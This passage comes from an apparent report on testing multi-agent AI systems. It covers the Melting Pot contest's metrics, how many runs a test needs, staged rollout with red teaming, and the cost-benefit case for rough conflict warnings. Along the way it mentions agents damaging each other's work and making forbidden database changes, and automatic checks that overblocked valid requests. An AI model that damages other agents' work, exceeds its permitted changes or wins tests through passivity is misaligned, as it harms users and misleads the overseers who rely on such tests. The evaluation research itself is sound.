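Reporting several measures, including the background agents' rewards, would have shown the flaws in the winning entries to the Melting Pot contest. Trivedi and colleagues concluded that they should have used more than one measure of welfare. They also thought that ranking teams game by game would have stopped entries from winning by excelling in only a few games. But low rewards for partners are not always a bad sign, since an agent may be defending itself or refusing to support a free rider. Using more measures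 also produces more false alarms. If ten independent measures each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about 40%. Combining the measures into one score brings back the problem of choosing weights.

Repeating runs is simple but can require many conversations. Judging by the spread among Zhu and Chang's four selected buyers, a test would need nearly 50 buyers to detect a gain of 37.6 reliably. With three runs per buyer with the guardrails and three without, that comes to almost 300 conversations, compared with the 24 in their repeat.

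In their 2025 guide for the Gradient Institute, Reid and colleagues advise organisations that control all of their own agents to test in stages that gradually increase the possible harm. Such an organisation might start with simulations, then let the agents handle a few real tasks under supervision, and widen their access only if the results are good. It would also check whether the simulation results agree with evidence from records of real use, comparisons with a baseline and red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make the system fail.

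Staged testing takes time, and its later stages expose real people to some risk. A small trial can also miss rare conflicts. If agents damage each other's work once in every 1,000 tasks, a trial of 300 tasks has only a 26% chance of including at least one case.

### Is an imperfect warning worth having?

One could reasonably reply to all these criticisms that a flawed test, even one that sometimes gives false alarms, may be better than none if missing a conflict would do serious harm.

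The reply is right when investigating a warning is cheap. In the example from the first section, 1% of the changes that one agent made to another's work were real conflicts, compared with about 15% of the changes that the marker flagged. Suppose investigating a flagged change costs $50 and, if the conflict is real, prevents all of its damage. Investigating is then worthwhile if a conflict would cause more than about $330 of damage. An alarm that flagged every change would also catch every conflict, but only 1% of its warnings would be real, so investigating them would be worthwhile only if a conflict would cause more than $5,000 of damage. A warning is therefore useful if conflict is clearly more common among flagged cases than among all cases, even when most warnings are false.

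This justifies using a rough measure to decide where to look, but not acting on every warning automatically. Im also tested automatic checks that could stop an agent before it changed a database. The checks did not significantly reduce forbidden changes, and in the episodes Im traced, they blocked valid requests because the summary they used left out details such as an order's status.

The reply also doesn't help much when the score is low. A company that relaxes its supervision because its agents did well on a test that rewards passivity or doesn't count harm to outsiders may be worse off than if it had never run the test.
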